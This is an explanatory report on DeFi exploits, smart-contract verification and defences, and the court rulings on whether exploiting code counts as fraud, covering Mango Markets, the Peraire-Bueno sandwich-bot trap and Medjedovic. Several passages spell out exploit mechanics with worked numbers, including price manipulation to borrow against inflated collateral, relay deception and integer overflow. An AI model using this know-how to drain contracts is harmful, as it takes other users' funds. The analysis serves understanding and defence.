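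Build Finance, a small organization on Ethereum, lost control of its contracts in February 2022 to someone who had bought a large number of its tokens. The buyer's first proposal to take control of the contract that issued the tokens failed after other members noticed it. A second passed because too few people voted against it. The buyer then created over a million tokens and sold them into liquidity pools for other people's ether, taking about $470,000. The pools kept buying the tokens at the price their formula set, although the tokens were by then almost worthless.

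The vote at Compound, one of the largest lending services on Ethereum, was much closer and more public. In July 2024 a large holder known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys proposed to move 499,000 of Compound's COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into a vault the group had set up. They presented the proposal as a way to earn a return on idle tokens. Two earlier versions had failed, but the third passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

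Compound already counted votes from an earlier block, but this made no difference because the group's supporters actually held their tokens or had votes delegated to them by other holders. The winning side represented less than 7% of the ten million COMP tokens. Opponents called the vote a governance attack, while the group said it had won under Compound's own rules.

### Whether a majority can steal

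Defenders of such takeovers argue that a majority vote gives legitimate control, which is what buyers of voting tokens pay for. The tokens were on sale to everyone, the sellers accepted the price, and members who didn't vote let others decide for them. Similarly, someone who buys most of a company's shares can replace its directors even if they object. Defenders also argue that there is little point in holding a vote if it counts only when the founders approve of the result.

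This is a good answer to anyone who objects only because an outsider bought influence, but it doesn't explain why the majority may keep the minority's money. Suppose a fund has 100 ether and 100 tokens, and one group owns 51 of the tokens. If the group votes to close the fund and pay the same amount for each token, it gets 51 ether. If it votes to pay only itself, it gets all 100, including 49 from the minority. The vote shows that the group had the power to make the payment, but people who pool their money normally give the majority power to manage it for everyone.

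The defence is weakest for Beanstalk. The attacker held a stake in the project only for the length of the transaction. If asked beforehand, depositors would very likely have refused to let such a person decide where their money went. Build Finance's buyer did risk money by buying tokens, but then used the vote to sell worthless new tokens to pools whose depositors may never have had a vote.

The Compound case is harder to judge. The group disclosed its plan and had to persuade or outvote a large opposition. Its supporters could call the transfer an investment, because Compound was to receive a claim on the vault. Opponents could reply that the people who would control the tokens had voted for the transfer themselves. A written rule against voting on payments to oneself would have helped, although the contract still could not have identified which addresses belonged to the group.

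Compound's rules delayed the transfer for two days after the vote, and the two sides used the time to negotiate. Humpy agreed to cancel the proposal. In return, Compound's contributors took up a plan to pay 30% of Compound's yearly reserves to any holder who locked up their COMP tokens.

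## Checking a contract against what was meant

Compound's members could have written a rule in advance that nobody may vote on a payment to themselves. Once a rule is written, programmers can prove that a contract obeys it, search the code for violations, or make the contract cancel any transaction that breaks it, but these methods only help if the rule is the right one.

### What a proof covers

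Formal verification can show that code meets its specification for every input and every sequence of calls, but the proof covers only the properties in the specification and holds only if its assumptions are true.

In 2016 Buterin gave an example of a property that suits this method. Someone who sends token A to a trading contract should either get the amount of token B they want or be able to take a full refund. Suppose Alice deposits 100 A and asks for at least 90 B by Friday. Anyone can call "fill", which pays Alice 90 B and gives the caller her 100 A. After Friday, Alice can call "refund" to take back her 100 A if nobody has filled the order. A proof might go like this:

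1. State an invariant, a property that must hold after every transaction. Here, either the order is open and the contract holds 100 A for Alice, or the order is closed and she has received 90 B or her 100 A.
2. Check that the invariant holds just after Alice's deposit.
3. Assume that it holds before a call, and check for each function that it still holds afterwards.

The third step covers sequences of any length, because each call starts from the state the last one left. A contract with 20 functions has 3.2 million possible sequences of five calls, but the third step needs only 20 checks. This is the best method available for checking combinations of calls, provided somebody can find the right invariant.

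The proof assumes that token A's contract moves 100 A when called, but some token contracts deduct a fee from each transfer, and others let an administrator freeze an account. It also assumes that Alice can get her refund call into a block, which rival players in the game Fomo3D could not do with their ticket purchases. If either assumption is false, Alice can lose her money even if the proof has no errors.

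Suppose the contract fills Alice's order from a liquidity pool, and a sandwich attacker pushes the price down until she receives exactly 90 B. The property still holds, because she agreed to accept 90. To rule out the attack, the specification would have to compare what Alice received with what she should have received. If every seller should receive the price from the start of the block, the pool would have to reject the second of two honest sales. If Alice should receive what she would have got without the attacker, the contract would have to identify the attacker.

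These difficulties support Buterin's claim that no theorem can establish "fairness". People can still prove particular claims about fairness. Ferreira and Parkes did so for their sequencing rule, but a block producer could still profit under it.

Formal verification can also miss an ordinary error. *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Compound lost over $80 million because of a miscalculated yield. Neither formal verification nor nine rounds of auditing by leading security firms had caught the error.

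### A bound on rounding errors

Rounding is easier to check by formal proof than fairness is, because the intended property is an equation. Trades in a constant-product pool without fees should leave the product of the reserves unchanged. *Formal State-Machine Models for Uniswap v3 Concentrated-Liquidity AMMs* proves how far whole-number arithmetic can change that product.

Let the pool hold X units of A and Y of B, with the product K = XY. Someone sells δ units of A, so the new reserve of A is X′ = X + δ. The new reserve of B, Y′, is K/X′ rounded down. Rounding removes less than one unit from Y′, so it removes less than X′ from the product:

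K − X′ ≤ X′Y′ ≤ K.

If neither reserve ever exceeds M units, one swap lowers the product by at most M, and n swaps lower it by at most nM. (The paper calls the limit B and the bound nB, but this report uses M to avoid confusion with token B.) When someone sells 100 A to a pool of 1,000 A and 1,000 B, the new reserve of B is rounded down from 909.09 to 909, and the product falls by 100, which is within the bound of 1,100.

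The seller in this example receives 91 B instead of 90.9, so the model rounds in the trader's favour, and the bound describes a pool with that flaw. A well-written pool rounds payouts down, so the product can't fall.

Suppose that after n swaps the pool again holds X units of A. Its product is at least K − nM, so its reserve of B is at least Y − nM/X, and the trader has taken at most nM/X units of B for nothing. If the reserves start at a million units each and never exceed ten million, six swaps can gain the trader at most 60 units. The paper's estimate is only a few units because it sets M at one million, the bottom of its range for the reserves. Either amount is negligible if a unit is a billionth of a billionth of an ether.

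The theorem assumes that the pool charges no fee and that the price stays within one of the narrow ranges into which Uniswap v3 divides its trading. It also assumes an upper limit on the reserves but no lower one, so it would not protect a pool that an attacker can nearly empty. In a pool with 1,000,000 units of A and 10 of B, the product is ten million, and each swap may lower it by a million or more. After ten swaps the theorem is still true, but its bound no longer rules out a product of zero.

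The attacker of Balancer created such a situation on purpose, although the theorem would not have applied directly to Balancer's stable pools, which used a different formula.

Setting a minimum reserve makes the bound useful again. If no swap may leave either reserve below m units, each swap can lower the product by at most a fraction 1/m, and n swaps can lower it by at most n/m. With a minimum of a million units, 75 swaps would lower the product by less than 0.01%.

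The paper also reports a computer search through 10,849 states of a tiny pool with at most 10 units of each token. The search found no series of swaps that returned the pool to its original reserves and left the trader richer. But the search could not have found one under any rounding rule. As the paper describes the model, swaps only move tokens between the trader and the pool, so if the pool has the same tokens as at the start, the trader does too.

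A trader can profit under the same rounding rule when the pool does not return to its original reserves. In a pool of 9 A and 9 B, the trader sells 1 A and receives 1 B, which leaves 10 A and 8 B. The trader then sells the 1 B. The new reserve of A is 80/9 rounded down, or 8, so the trader receives 2 A. After two swaps, the trader has gained 1 A, a ninth of the pool's original A. The computer checked the stated property correctly, but that was not the property the pool's depositors would care about.

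### The value that a group of contracts gives away

Alice's guarantee and the rounding bound each concern one contract. An economic specification can instead limit the profit anyone can extract from several contracts together. In *Clockwork Finance*, Babel, Daian and colleagues (2021) proposed automating the analysis of economic security in smart contracts, including combinations of contracts.

Such an analysis generally starts with a set of contracts, their balances and the transactions users have sent. It then searches for the sequence of transactions, including any an attacker might add, that would give the attacker the largest profit. If that profit exceeds what the specification allows, the search has found both a violation and the transactions an attacker would use to cause it.

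Take the two pools from the flash-loan example, one with 1,000 A and 1,000 B and the other with 1,320 A and 1,000 B. With either pool alone, a person who borrows tokens and has to return them can't make anything. With both, someone who borrows x of A, sells it in the first pool and sells the resulting B in the second makes

1,320x / (1,000 + 2x) − x.

Borrowing 100 A makes a profit of 10 A, as before, but borrowing about 74.5 A makes the most, 11.1 A. The profit comes from using the pools together, so nobody could find it by checking each pool separately.

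An exhaustive search soon becomes too large. Even with fixed amounts, ten transactions can be ordered in 3.6 million ways and twenty in more than two billion billion. Several of the same researchers later worked on Lanturn, which measures economic security "through adaptive learning", according to the references in *A quantitative notion of economic security for smart contract compositions* (2025).

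The search also covers only the contracts included in the model, and it can't determine which profits are wrong. The 11.1 A comes from ordinary arbitrage, and a specification that set the permitted profit at zero would rule out that trade along with every sandwich attack.

### What automated tools find

Many tools examine contracts without a specification for the particular project. They look for general patterns, such as reentrancy.

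Zhang and colleagues collected 462 serious bugs from public audit contests held between April 2021 and June 2022, and 54 from exploit and bug-bounty reports in the first half of 2022. An ordinary remote user could exploit 341 of the contest bugs and 44 of the reported bugs through the contract. The researchers compared these bugs with the types that 37 existing methods were built to detect. Even if every tool worked perfectly, the tools would miss 79.5% of the bugs in each group, largely because they check general properties rather than the rules of a particular kind of business, such as lending. Most of the missed bugs still belonged to types that recur across projects.

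Tools may miss less than 80% of all the bugs programmers write, because developers may already have used them to remove the easy ones before the contests. Human auditors also had trouble. Of the bugs beyond the tools' reach, 54% were each reported by only one contestant, as were 52% of those within it.

In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues ran five tools on the contracts involved in 127 attacks, which had cost $2.3 billion. The tools were designed to detect the type of flaw behind 32 of the attacks, or a quarter, which is close to the share Zhang and colleagues found. But they detected only 11, all involving reentrancy, which together had cost $149 million.

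Chaliasos and colleagues add that tools which require a user to supply a property might have prevented 47 attacks. They got this number by counting the attacks in two categories, missing checks and logic errors, without running any such tools. It is therefore an upper limit, which assumes that developers would have written the right property every time.

False alarms are a problem too. Chaliasos and colleagues surveyed 49 developers and auditors, and 38% of the auditors did not find security tools useful. Even the test sets contain false alarms. *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025) tried to exploit 143 contracts that a standard test set labels vulnerable, and succeeded with 91. Most of the others had flaws that only the owner could reach or that did no harm. The test sets are also old. *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities, Tools, and Benchmarks* (2024) found only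 two that used Solidity 0.8, though most real projects already did.

One response is to have a program write the properties. *An Automated Analyzer for Financial Security of Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2022) describes FASVERIF, which generates financial properties for a contract and then tries to prove them. It found 13 exploitable contracts, ten of which other automated tools had missed. The studies by Zhang et al. and Chaliasos et al. are three years old and predate the AI systems that search for exploits, so their percentages apply to an earlier generation of tools.

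### Guards that cancel a transaction

A contract can also check an invariant while it runs and cancel any transaction that breaks it. Programmers can add this check without proving anything about the rest of the code.

*Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this would have helped in 27 attacks on Ethereum from 2020 to 2022. In one of them, in October 2020, an attacker stole about $33.8 million from Harvest Finance, a service that invested deposits. The attack was the first transaction in which a contract, rather than a person's own account, called Harvest's withdrawal function. It also withdrew more money and used more gas than any earlier transaction.

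The researchers took 23 common kinds of guard and set their limits automatically from the first 70% of each contract's past transactions. They used the remaining 30% to count how many honest transactions each guard would have blocked. They also judged by hand whether an attacker who knew about the guard could have got around it.

| Guard | Attacks blocked, of 27 | Blocked attacks that could be adapted for similar profit | Honest transactions blocked |
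|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the gas supplied with a call | 18 | 17 | 2.4% |
| No calls from other contracts | 15 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Cap on tokens paid out per call | 17 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Strict combination | 23 | 3 | 3.99% |
| Lenient combination | 20 | 2 | 0.28% |

The guard at the top of the table is nearly useless, because an attacker can supply a different amount of gas. The strict combination blocks any transaction that comes from another contract, uses too much gas or moves an unusually large amount. The lenient one also blocks calls from other contracts, but it blocks large transfers only if the transaction also breaks a timing rule. Chen and colleagues chose the two combinations based on their results against these same 27 attacks, so both would probably do worse against new ones.

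Refusing calls from other contracts is effective because complicated attacks need a contract to run their steps in a single transaction, and 17 of the 27 attacks used flash loans. But it also excludes companies that keep their money in multi-signature wallets and prevents later services from building on the contract.

A cap on each payment looks easy to evade by splitting. Honest users could have done so in all ten of the false alarms that Chen and colleagues sampled. Yet the cap would have left the attacker with no profit in 12 of the 17 attacks it blocked. One reason is that an attack can have a cost that recurs every time. Suppose each round costs c, earns a fraction g of the amount withdrawn, and can withdraw at most L. Then n rounds earn

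n(gL − c).

If the attacker spends 15 to distort a price and earns 1% of what they withdraw, one withdrawal of 10,000 earns a profit of 85. If each withdrawal is capped at 1,000, each round earns 10 and costs 15, so extra rounds add to the loss. But if the attacker can distort the price once and withdraw ten times before it recovers, the profit is 85 again. The contract then needs a second rule that limits repeated calls.

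Guards based on changing prices did badly. One that required a price to stay within its past range blocked an average of 22.3% of honest transactions. A contract with such a guard can stop working altogether when the market moves, until someone with the power to do so changes the range.

In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) wrote guards by hand for attacks that had already happened. In one attack from 2018, a token contract multiplied the number of recipients by the amount each would receive, to check that the sender had enough tokens. The attacker named two recipients and an amount of 2²⁵⁵. The product was 2²⁵⁶, one more than the largest number the contract could store, so it wrapped around to zero and the check passed. The guard rejects any amount larger than the largest storable number divided by the number of recipients.

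Bobadilla and colleagues wrote working guards for 28 of the 53 attacks they tried, allowing up to eight hours for each contract and knowing in advance what each attack looked like. Their collection includes only those 28 attacks, which is why the guards stopped every attack in it.

They also reran 108,637 earlier transactions with the guards, and 98.3% had the same result as before. However, two contracts account for 93% of those transactions. Across the other contracts, the guards changed the results of about 19% of transactions. Of the 1,526 changed transactions, 969 were at five contracts whose guards were too strict. At Yearn, which invests deposits, the guard let only the project's governance address call one function, which would have blocked 88 routine calls by a maintenance bot.

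It is harder to tell what was meant in the case of the exchange Nimbus. Its guard enforced the constant-product rule and would have affected 466 of 862 earlier transactions. Bobadilla and colleagues classify these as misuse because the trades went beyond what the pool's design allowed. But they also describe the users as ordinary traders, who may have thought the pool was giving them the correct price. The researchers inferred the intended rule from the code and from reports written after the theft, and more than half of the pool's earlier transactions broke it.

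Three automatic tools together recovered only two of the 28 handwritten guards. That figure may be too low, because the comparison looked for the same guard, and a different one might also have stopped the attack. Still, people mostly have to find the right property themselves.

### Delays, caps and pauses

A proof or guard built on a wrong specification will not help, so designers also limit how much anyone can take before people react. Buterin recommended this in 2016, calling it defence in depth. He cited the waiting period that had trapped The DAO's stolen ether, and a plan by MakerDAO, a lending project, to delay changes to its rules so that unhappy token holders could sell first.

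A **timelock** delays an approved action. If depositors need one day to notice a harmful change and three days to withdraw, a two-day timelock protects hardly anyone, while a five-day one protects those who are paying attention. But the delay also applies to repairs, so a developer who finds a flaw has to publish the correction and then wait five days, during which anyone can compare the new code with the old and work out how to attack. A timelock on rule changes also doesn't prevent theft through functions that are already open to everyone, as happened at Euler.

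A **withdrawal cap** limits losses through those functions. If a fund of 1,000 ether pays out at most 50 a day, an attacker can take no more than 50 before the next day. The cap has to apply to the whole fund, because an attacker could evade a limit of 50 per address by using 20 addresses. Honest depositors may then have to wait up to 20 days if everyone wants to leave. Someone could also block everyone else's withdrawals by depositing and withdrawing the same 50 ether every day, which would cost little more than gas. The contract can prevent this by applying the cap to withdrawals minus deposits, but a large depositor who is really leaving can still take the whole day's allowance.

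A **pause** lets somebody stop the contract entirely. It can't stop a theft that finishes in one transaction, but it can protect whatever money is left if the keyholder acts in time. The power to pause is also a new privileged role, and anyone who steals the key can freeze everyone's money and demand a ransom. Letting the power expire reduces that danger, but then nobody can pause the contract when a flaw is discovered later, as happened with Balancer's older pools.

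A safer arrangement separates the power to stop a payment from the power to take funds. Suppose an owner can propose any payment, but a guardian who can't propose payments has two days to cancel it. A thief with the owner's key also has to steal the guardian's key or hope that the guardian isn't watching. A thief with only the guardian's key can block payments but can't receive one. If the owner's key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year and the guardian has a 5% chance of failing to respond, the risk of losing the fund falls from 2% to 0.1%. This assumes the two failures are independent, which they aren't if the same people hold both keys or sign with the same software.

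The guardian can still do harm without taking anything from the contract. A guardian who can pause a lending service could do so during a market crash, when borrowers need to add collateral, and profit from a bet against the service's token. A guardian who can cancel every action can also cancel their own dismissal. Designers can exempt dismissals from the guardian's veto, but a thief with the owner's key can then dismiss the guardian before proposing the payment. A much longer delay for dismissals gives depositors time to notice and withdraw their funds.

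Attackers target the people who hold emergency powers. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), drawing on public incident reports, lists a loss of about $280 million in 2026 at the trading service Drift Protocol. The attackers used social engineering (deceiving people instead of breaking code) and abused the control held by the project's Security Council.

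## How courts decide whether following the code is an offence

Delays and caps limit how much an attacker can take, but courts still have to decide whether the attacker may keep it. By November 2026, federal judges in New York had thrown out the wire-fraud charges in two prominent cases, though neither judge held that a smart contract's code overrides the law.

### The "code is law" defence

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularized the phrase "code is law" in 1999. He meant that software restricts what people can do much as laws do, and that the public should therefore care who writes it. Traders later turned it into a defence with three premises:

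1. People who use a smart contract agree to its code and to nothing else.
2. The defendant did only what the code allowed.
3. Someone who takes what an agreement allows them to take does not wrong the other parties.

If all three are true, the defendant took nothing wrongfully.

The first premise had its best support at The DAO, whose terms stated that no other document could add obligations to those in the code. Most contracts have no such terms. Defendants argue that the code must then be the whole agreement, but the parties may equally have made no agreement, in which case nobody consented to the loss. Taking an unlocked bicycle is theft even though the bicycle has no terms of use. Users also rely on websites, user guides and the labels on buttons, because few of them can read the code.

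The second premise depends on code having one fixed meaning. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, argues in *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous* (2019) that code has one only as long as people agree on how computers should run it. When most of Ethereum's users adopted the fork that undid The DAO's losses and a minority refused, the same calls to the same code had two different results. Grimmelmann's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks code can replace human judgment altogether. It is less useful against most defendants, because both sides usually agree about what the code did and disagree about whether the defendant was entitled to use it that way.

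The third premise fails if the defendant deceived someone. A telephone network transmits lies as well as truth, but that doesn't excuse a caller who commits fraud. IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial* reports that prosecutor Danielle Kudla made this comparison in a 2025 trial, arguing that on the phone or on Ethereum, "you can't tell a lie and deceive people to get their money".

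Kudla's argument about lying reflects the law she was using. In the United States, ordinary theft is mostly a matter for the states, so federal prosecutors tend to charge wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to get money or property by deception. They must prove that the defendant intended to deceive and made a material misrepresentation, a falsehood that could influence the recipient's decision. A defendant who had no right to the money can therefore still win if nothing they did amounted to a lie.

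### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading and lending service on Solana. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million of other users' deposits from it by raising the price of his own collateral.

Suppose a trader opens two accounts at such a service and puts $5 million in each. The first account sells the second a contract on 100 million tokens at 4 cents. For every cent the token's price rises, the second account gains $1 million and the first loses the same amount. The trader then buys the token on other exchanges, where few people trade it, until the price reaches 44 cents. The second account now shows a gain of $40 million, and the service lets it borrow $30 million of other people's deposits against that gain. The trader withdraws the $30 million and abandons both accounts, along with the original $10 million. That leaves a profit of $20 million, minus any loss on the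 tokens bought to raise the price.

Avraham Eisenberg called his exploit of Mango Markets a "successful and legal trading strategy", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions, for two unrelated reasons.

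The judge vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not sufficiently linked Eisenberg's trading to New York. Prosecutors must hold a trial in a district with enough connection to the crime, a requirement known as venue. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) notes that courts rarely overturn a jury's verdict on this ground, which has nothing to do with code or intent. Since the judge did not acquit Eisenberg of these charges, the government could still consider prosecuting him on them again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

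The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the prosecutors had not proved a false statement. They argued that by pressing "borrow", Eisenberg promised to repay. The judge replied that Mango had no terms of service and never asked users to promise repayment, and that the button could just as well have read "access collateral". The prosecutors also argued that he presented his collateral as valuable. But the platform measured its value automatically, so in the judge's view Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue".

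A pawnshop customer may likewise take the cash and never come back, leaving the shop with the watch. A customer who passes off a fake watch as gold has lied, but Eisenberg's position really was worth what the platform measured while he held the price up. If he did anything wrong, it was creating that price. The law against market manipulation covers this much more directly than wire fraud does, but the manipulation conviction was one of the two overturned for improper venue.

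A "code is law" defence would also have been weak against that charge. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge assessed the trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. The rules in Mango's code were not relevant to those trades. A contract can at most set terms for its own users, and people who trade the same token elsewhere have not agreed to those terms.

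Prosecutors appealed against the wire-fraud acquittal, and in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 they argued that the word "borrow" itself implies repayment. They added that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy until they repaid the loan. They also compared Mango's code to the programs banks use to approve loans, arguing that people controlled it and could pause it.

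The comparison with banks is a good answer to the idea that nobody can defraud a machine. A person who types a false income into a bank's website has lied to the bank, even if no employee reads the form. But Eisenberg entered no false information, so the appeal depends on the user guide to show that he made a promise. The guide is at least a partial specification, which The DAO's investors lacked.

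In November 2026, another New York judge relied on the acquittal, so the appeal had evidently not succeeded by then. Civil suits by US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, were still pending when Eisenberg's convictions were overturned, according to Digital Money Box's *Judge overturns fraud convictions in Mango Markets exploit case*. Eisenberg received a four-year prison sentence in a separate case for possessing child sexual abuse material.

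### The brothers who trapped sandwich bots

In April 2023 Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took about $25 million from three traders who ran sandwich bots. The brothers ran Ethereum validators. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) describe the scheme:

1. When one of their validators was about to propose a block, the brothers sent eight lures to the mempool. These were large orders to buy rarely traded tokens.
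2. The bots prepared to sandwich the lures by buying the same tokens first.
3. To get the block's contents from the relay, the brothers' validator signed a block header with two important fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. The relay did not check those fields and revealed the contents.
4. The network rejected the invalid block, so the brothers could publish a different one. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced the lures with sales of the same tokens.

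Suppose a no-fee pool holds 1,000 dollars and 1,000 tokens, and the brothers already own 900 tokens. The bots spend 9,000 dollars on 900 tokens, which leaves the pool with 10,000 dollars and 100 tokens. The brothers then sell their 900 tokens for 9,000 dollars, which returns the pool to its starting balances. The bots can now sell their tokens for only about 474 dollars. The bots' owners risked this much because they relied on the bundle staying whole.

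The trial in Manhattan ended on 7 November 2025 without a verdict. One juror later told prosecutors that "finding the appropriate standard was a struggle for us". The two sides had disagreed about what state of mind the law required. According to DL News, prosecutors said the brothers could be guilty even if they did not know their actions were illegal. That is the usual rule in fraud cases, where the defendant must intend to deceive but does not have to know which law forbids it.

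Prosecutors wanted a second trial, but Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges on 16 November 2026 because she found no material misrepresentation among the three possibilities she considered.

The first was the lures. She held that a pending transaction is not a promise that it will enter a particular block or bundle. She added that nobody who sends a transaction to the public mempool would agree to a sandwich attack. The ruling went against the owners of sandwich bots, and her view contradicts a claim often made by defenders of sandwiching, that traders agree to it through their slippage limits.

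The two zeros were false, but the relay did not check them and would have revealed the block whatever those fields contained. They were therefore not material, because a false statement is material only if it makes a difference to what the recipient does.

The signature raised the hardest question because the relay did depend on it. Prosecutors treated it as a promise to publish a valid block. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), Judge Clarke found they had not ruled out that it could instead mean the validator would either propose the block or pay a penalty. At a hearing earlier in the year, she had asked whether the penalty operated like a rule. James's lawyer answered that it was only a "disincentive", according to DL News' *Court dispatch*.

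This resembles a theory the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes proposed in 1897, that a contract obliges people only to keep their promise or pay damages. Damages normally cover the other side's loss, but the brothers' penalty was about 1 ether, then worth roughly $1,800, for a scheme that cost the traders $25 million. The people who designed or used the system are unlikely to have regarded this as a fair price for breaking the commitment. But that argument relies on what people expected, and Judge Clarke, following the Eisenberg ruling, held that expectations about how a system works do not create promises.

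She also distinguished the lures from spoofing, in which a trader creates a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Spoofing can be fraud because the rules of regulated markets forbid it, so other traders there can take an order as genuine. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her describing Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

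Kudla had argued that MEV-Boost had written specifications, according to which its design prevented validators from changing blocks. Flashbots had also fixed the flaw within 24 hours. By Sirer's standard for The DAO, the specifications made the brothers' scheme a hack. But in Judge Clarke's view, the evidence only described how the software worked and did not bind anyone to follow it, so a specification could show that a program had a bug without making it a crime to use the bug.

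The DeFi Education Fund (2025) filed a proposed brief in support of acquittal. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency think tank, also opposed a conviction, warning that it would impose an "alien code of conduct" on validators. Both groups had reason to worry that any departure from a technical document might be treated as a crime. But the danger was probably smaller than Coin Center suggested, because prosecutors would still have had to prove an intent to deceive, which would have protected people who simply ran faulty software.

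The ruling doesn't establish that the brothers were entitled to the money. Judge Clarke wrote that she was not deciding whether their behaviour was right or moral, "or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". She accepted that the scheme might have gone against the spirit of MEV-Boost's design. Steptoe suggests that clearer rules or binding terms might have made the case more like spoofing. But a website's terms are unlikely to bind someone who calls the contract directly without ever visiting the site.

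Prosecutors can't appeal this acquittal. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the ban on trying people twice for the same offence prevents an appeal when a judge acquits after a jury fails to agree, because a successful appeal would lead to a second trial. In Eisenberg's case, however, the jury had reached a verdict, so an appeals court can restore it without another trial.

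### What the programmer knew

In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal decided *Quoine v B2C2*, a civil case about automated trades that had gone wrong, and the outcome depended on what someone knew. The case concerned an ordinary trading platform, not a smart contract, but both sides of the disputed trades were programs.

B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to buy and sell on Quoine's exchange. On 19 April 2017, a fault at Quoine stopped the exchange's own program from posting offers. Quoine's system then calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought ether for them at whatever price was available. The only offers left were B2C2's, at about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market price was about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that were worth about 12 bitcoin.

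Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described completed trades as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that the trades were void because of a mistake. Under Singapore law, a court can set a contract aside if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. In some circumstances, a court can also do this if the other side behaved unconscionably and should have known about the mistake.

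No person at B2C2 had been watching when the trades took place, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority reasoned in four steps:

1. The programs only did what people had written them to do and knew nothing themselves, so the relevant knowledge was that of the person who wrote B2C2's program.
2. The court should consider what this person knew when writing the program, and anything they learned before the trade.
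3. It should ask whether they knew, or should have known, that nobody would accept the offer except by mistake.
4. It should ask whether they wrote the program to take advantage of such a mistake.

B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for when the program could not get enough market data, to protect the firm from trading at a bad price. He did not foresee that Quoine's system would break down and force its customers to buy at that price. The majority therefore let the trades stand and held Quoine liable for breach of contract. It also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, rather than about the price in the contract.

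One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and such a trader would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong. His test is easier to apply when nobody can find the programmer or a hundred people worked on the code. But it also lets a losing party cancel a trade based on knowledge that nobody had at the time.

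A court using the majority's method would treat identical code differently depending on why somebody wrote it. If Boonen had known that Quoine's system was about to fail and had set the price at 10 bitcoin to exploit the forced purchases, B2C2 would probably have lost. His emails, earlier versions of the program and answers under questioning could show what he knew and intended. Much the same kinds of evidence could distinguish Rubixi's forgotten constructor from a game in which players compete to become the owner.

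The method can show that someone planned to exploit a mistake, as the Peraire-Bueno brothers clearly did. That isn't enough to convict someone of wire fraud in the United States, where prosecutors must also prove that the defendant lied.

### Medjedovic and the charges besides fraud

Prosecutors in Brooklyn have charged Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian mathematics graduate, over two exploits that together took about $65 million. The Justice Department said in February 2025 that he borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars in tokens and used them for trades he knew would make the contracts miscalculate.

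The first exploit, in October 2021, took about $16.5 million from Indexed Finance, whose pools each held several tokens. The code estimated each pool's value from only one of them. An attacker could use borrowed money to buy most of that token, making the whole pool look nearly worthless, and then get shares in it cheaply. A company that had lost money sued in Ontario, and the court ordered Medjedovic to place the tokens with an independent custodian while the case continued. He did not appear, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

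The second exploit took about $48.8 million from the exchange KyberSwap in November 2023. KyberSwap's pools divided prices into ranges and adjusted the available liquidity whenever the price crossed a boundary. The attacker sized a trade so precisely that rounding moved the price just past a boundary without triggering the adjustment. When the price came back, the contract added the same liquidity a second time and paid out as if the pool held more tokens than it did. Prosecutors allege that Medjedovic calculated these trades in advance and called the result a "glitch". If they prove this, the Singapore majority's questions about knowledge and purpose would be easy to answer.

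They also allege that he then demanded control of KyberSwap in exchange for returning half of the money. The indictment therefore contains charges that depend less on finding a lie:

| Charge | What prosecutors have to show, roughly | How far "code is law" could help him |
|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | He got money through a material falsehood | A lot, if the judge follows the Eisenberg and Peraire-Bueno rulings |
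| Unauthorized damage to a protected computer | He sent commands that intentionally caused damage without permission | Somewhat, since anyone may call a public contract, though perhaps not to make it malfunction |
| Attempted extortion | He tried to get property by wrongfully exploiting fear, including fear of financial loss | Little, unless he can show that the tokens were rightfully his to bargain with |
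| Money laundering and conspiracy to launder money | He handled, or agreed to handle, the proceeds of a crime | Only if it defeats the charge for the crime that produced the money |

The wire-fraud charge has the same weakness as the one against Eisenberg. Prosecutors describe the trades as deceptive, but the trades were real, and the contracts' own arithmetic produced the wrong result. The computer-damage charge avoids this problem because it depends on permission rather than deception. Judges would have to decide whether someone who publishes a contract for anyone to call has authorized every call it accepts, which is close to the first premise of the "code is law" defence.

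Medjedovic was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. The rulings by Judges Subramanian and Clarke don't bind a judge in Brooklyn, but a decision in the Eisenberg appeal would, because the same appeals court covers both districts.

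## What the exploits suggest about rules for AI agents

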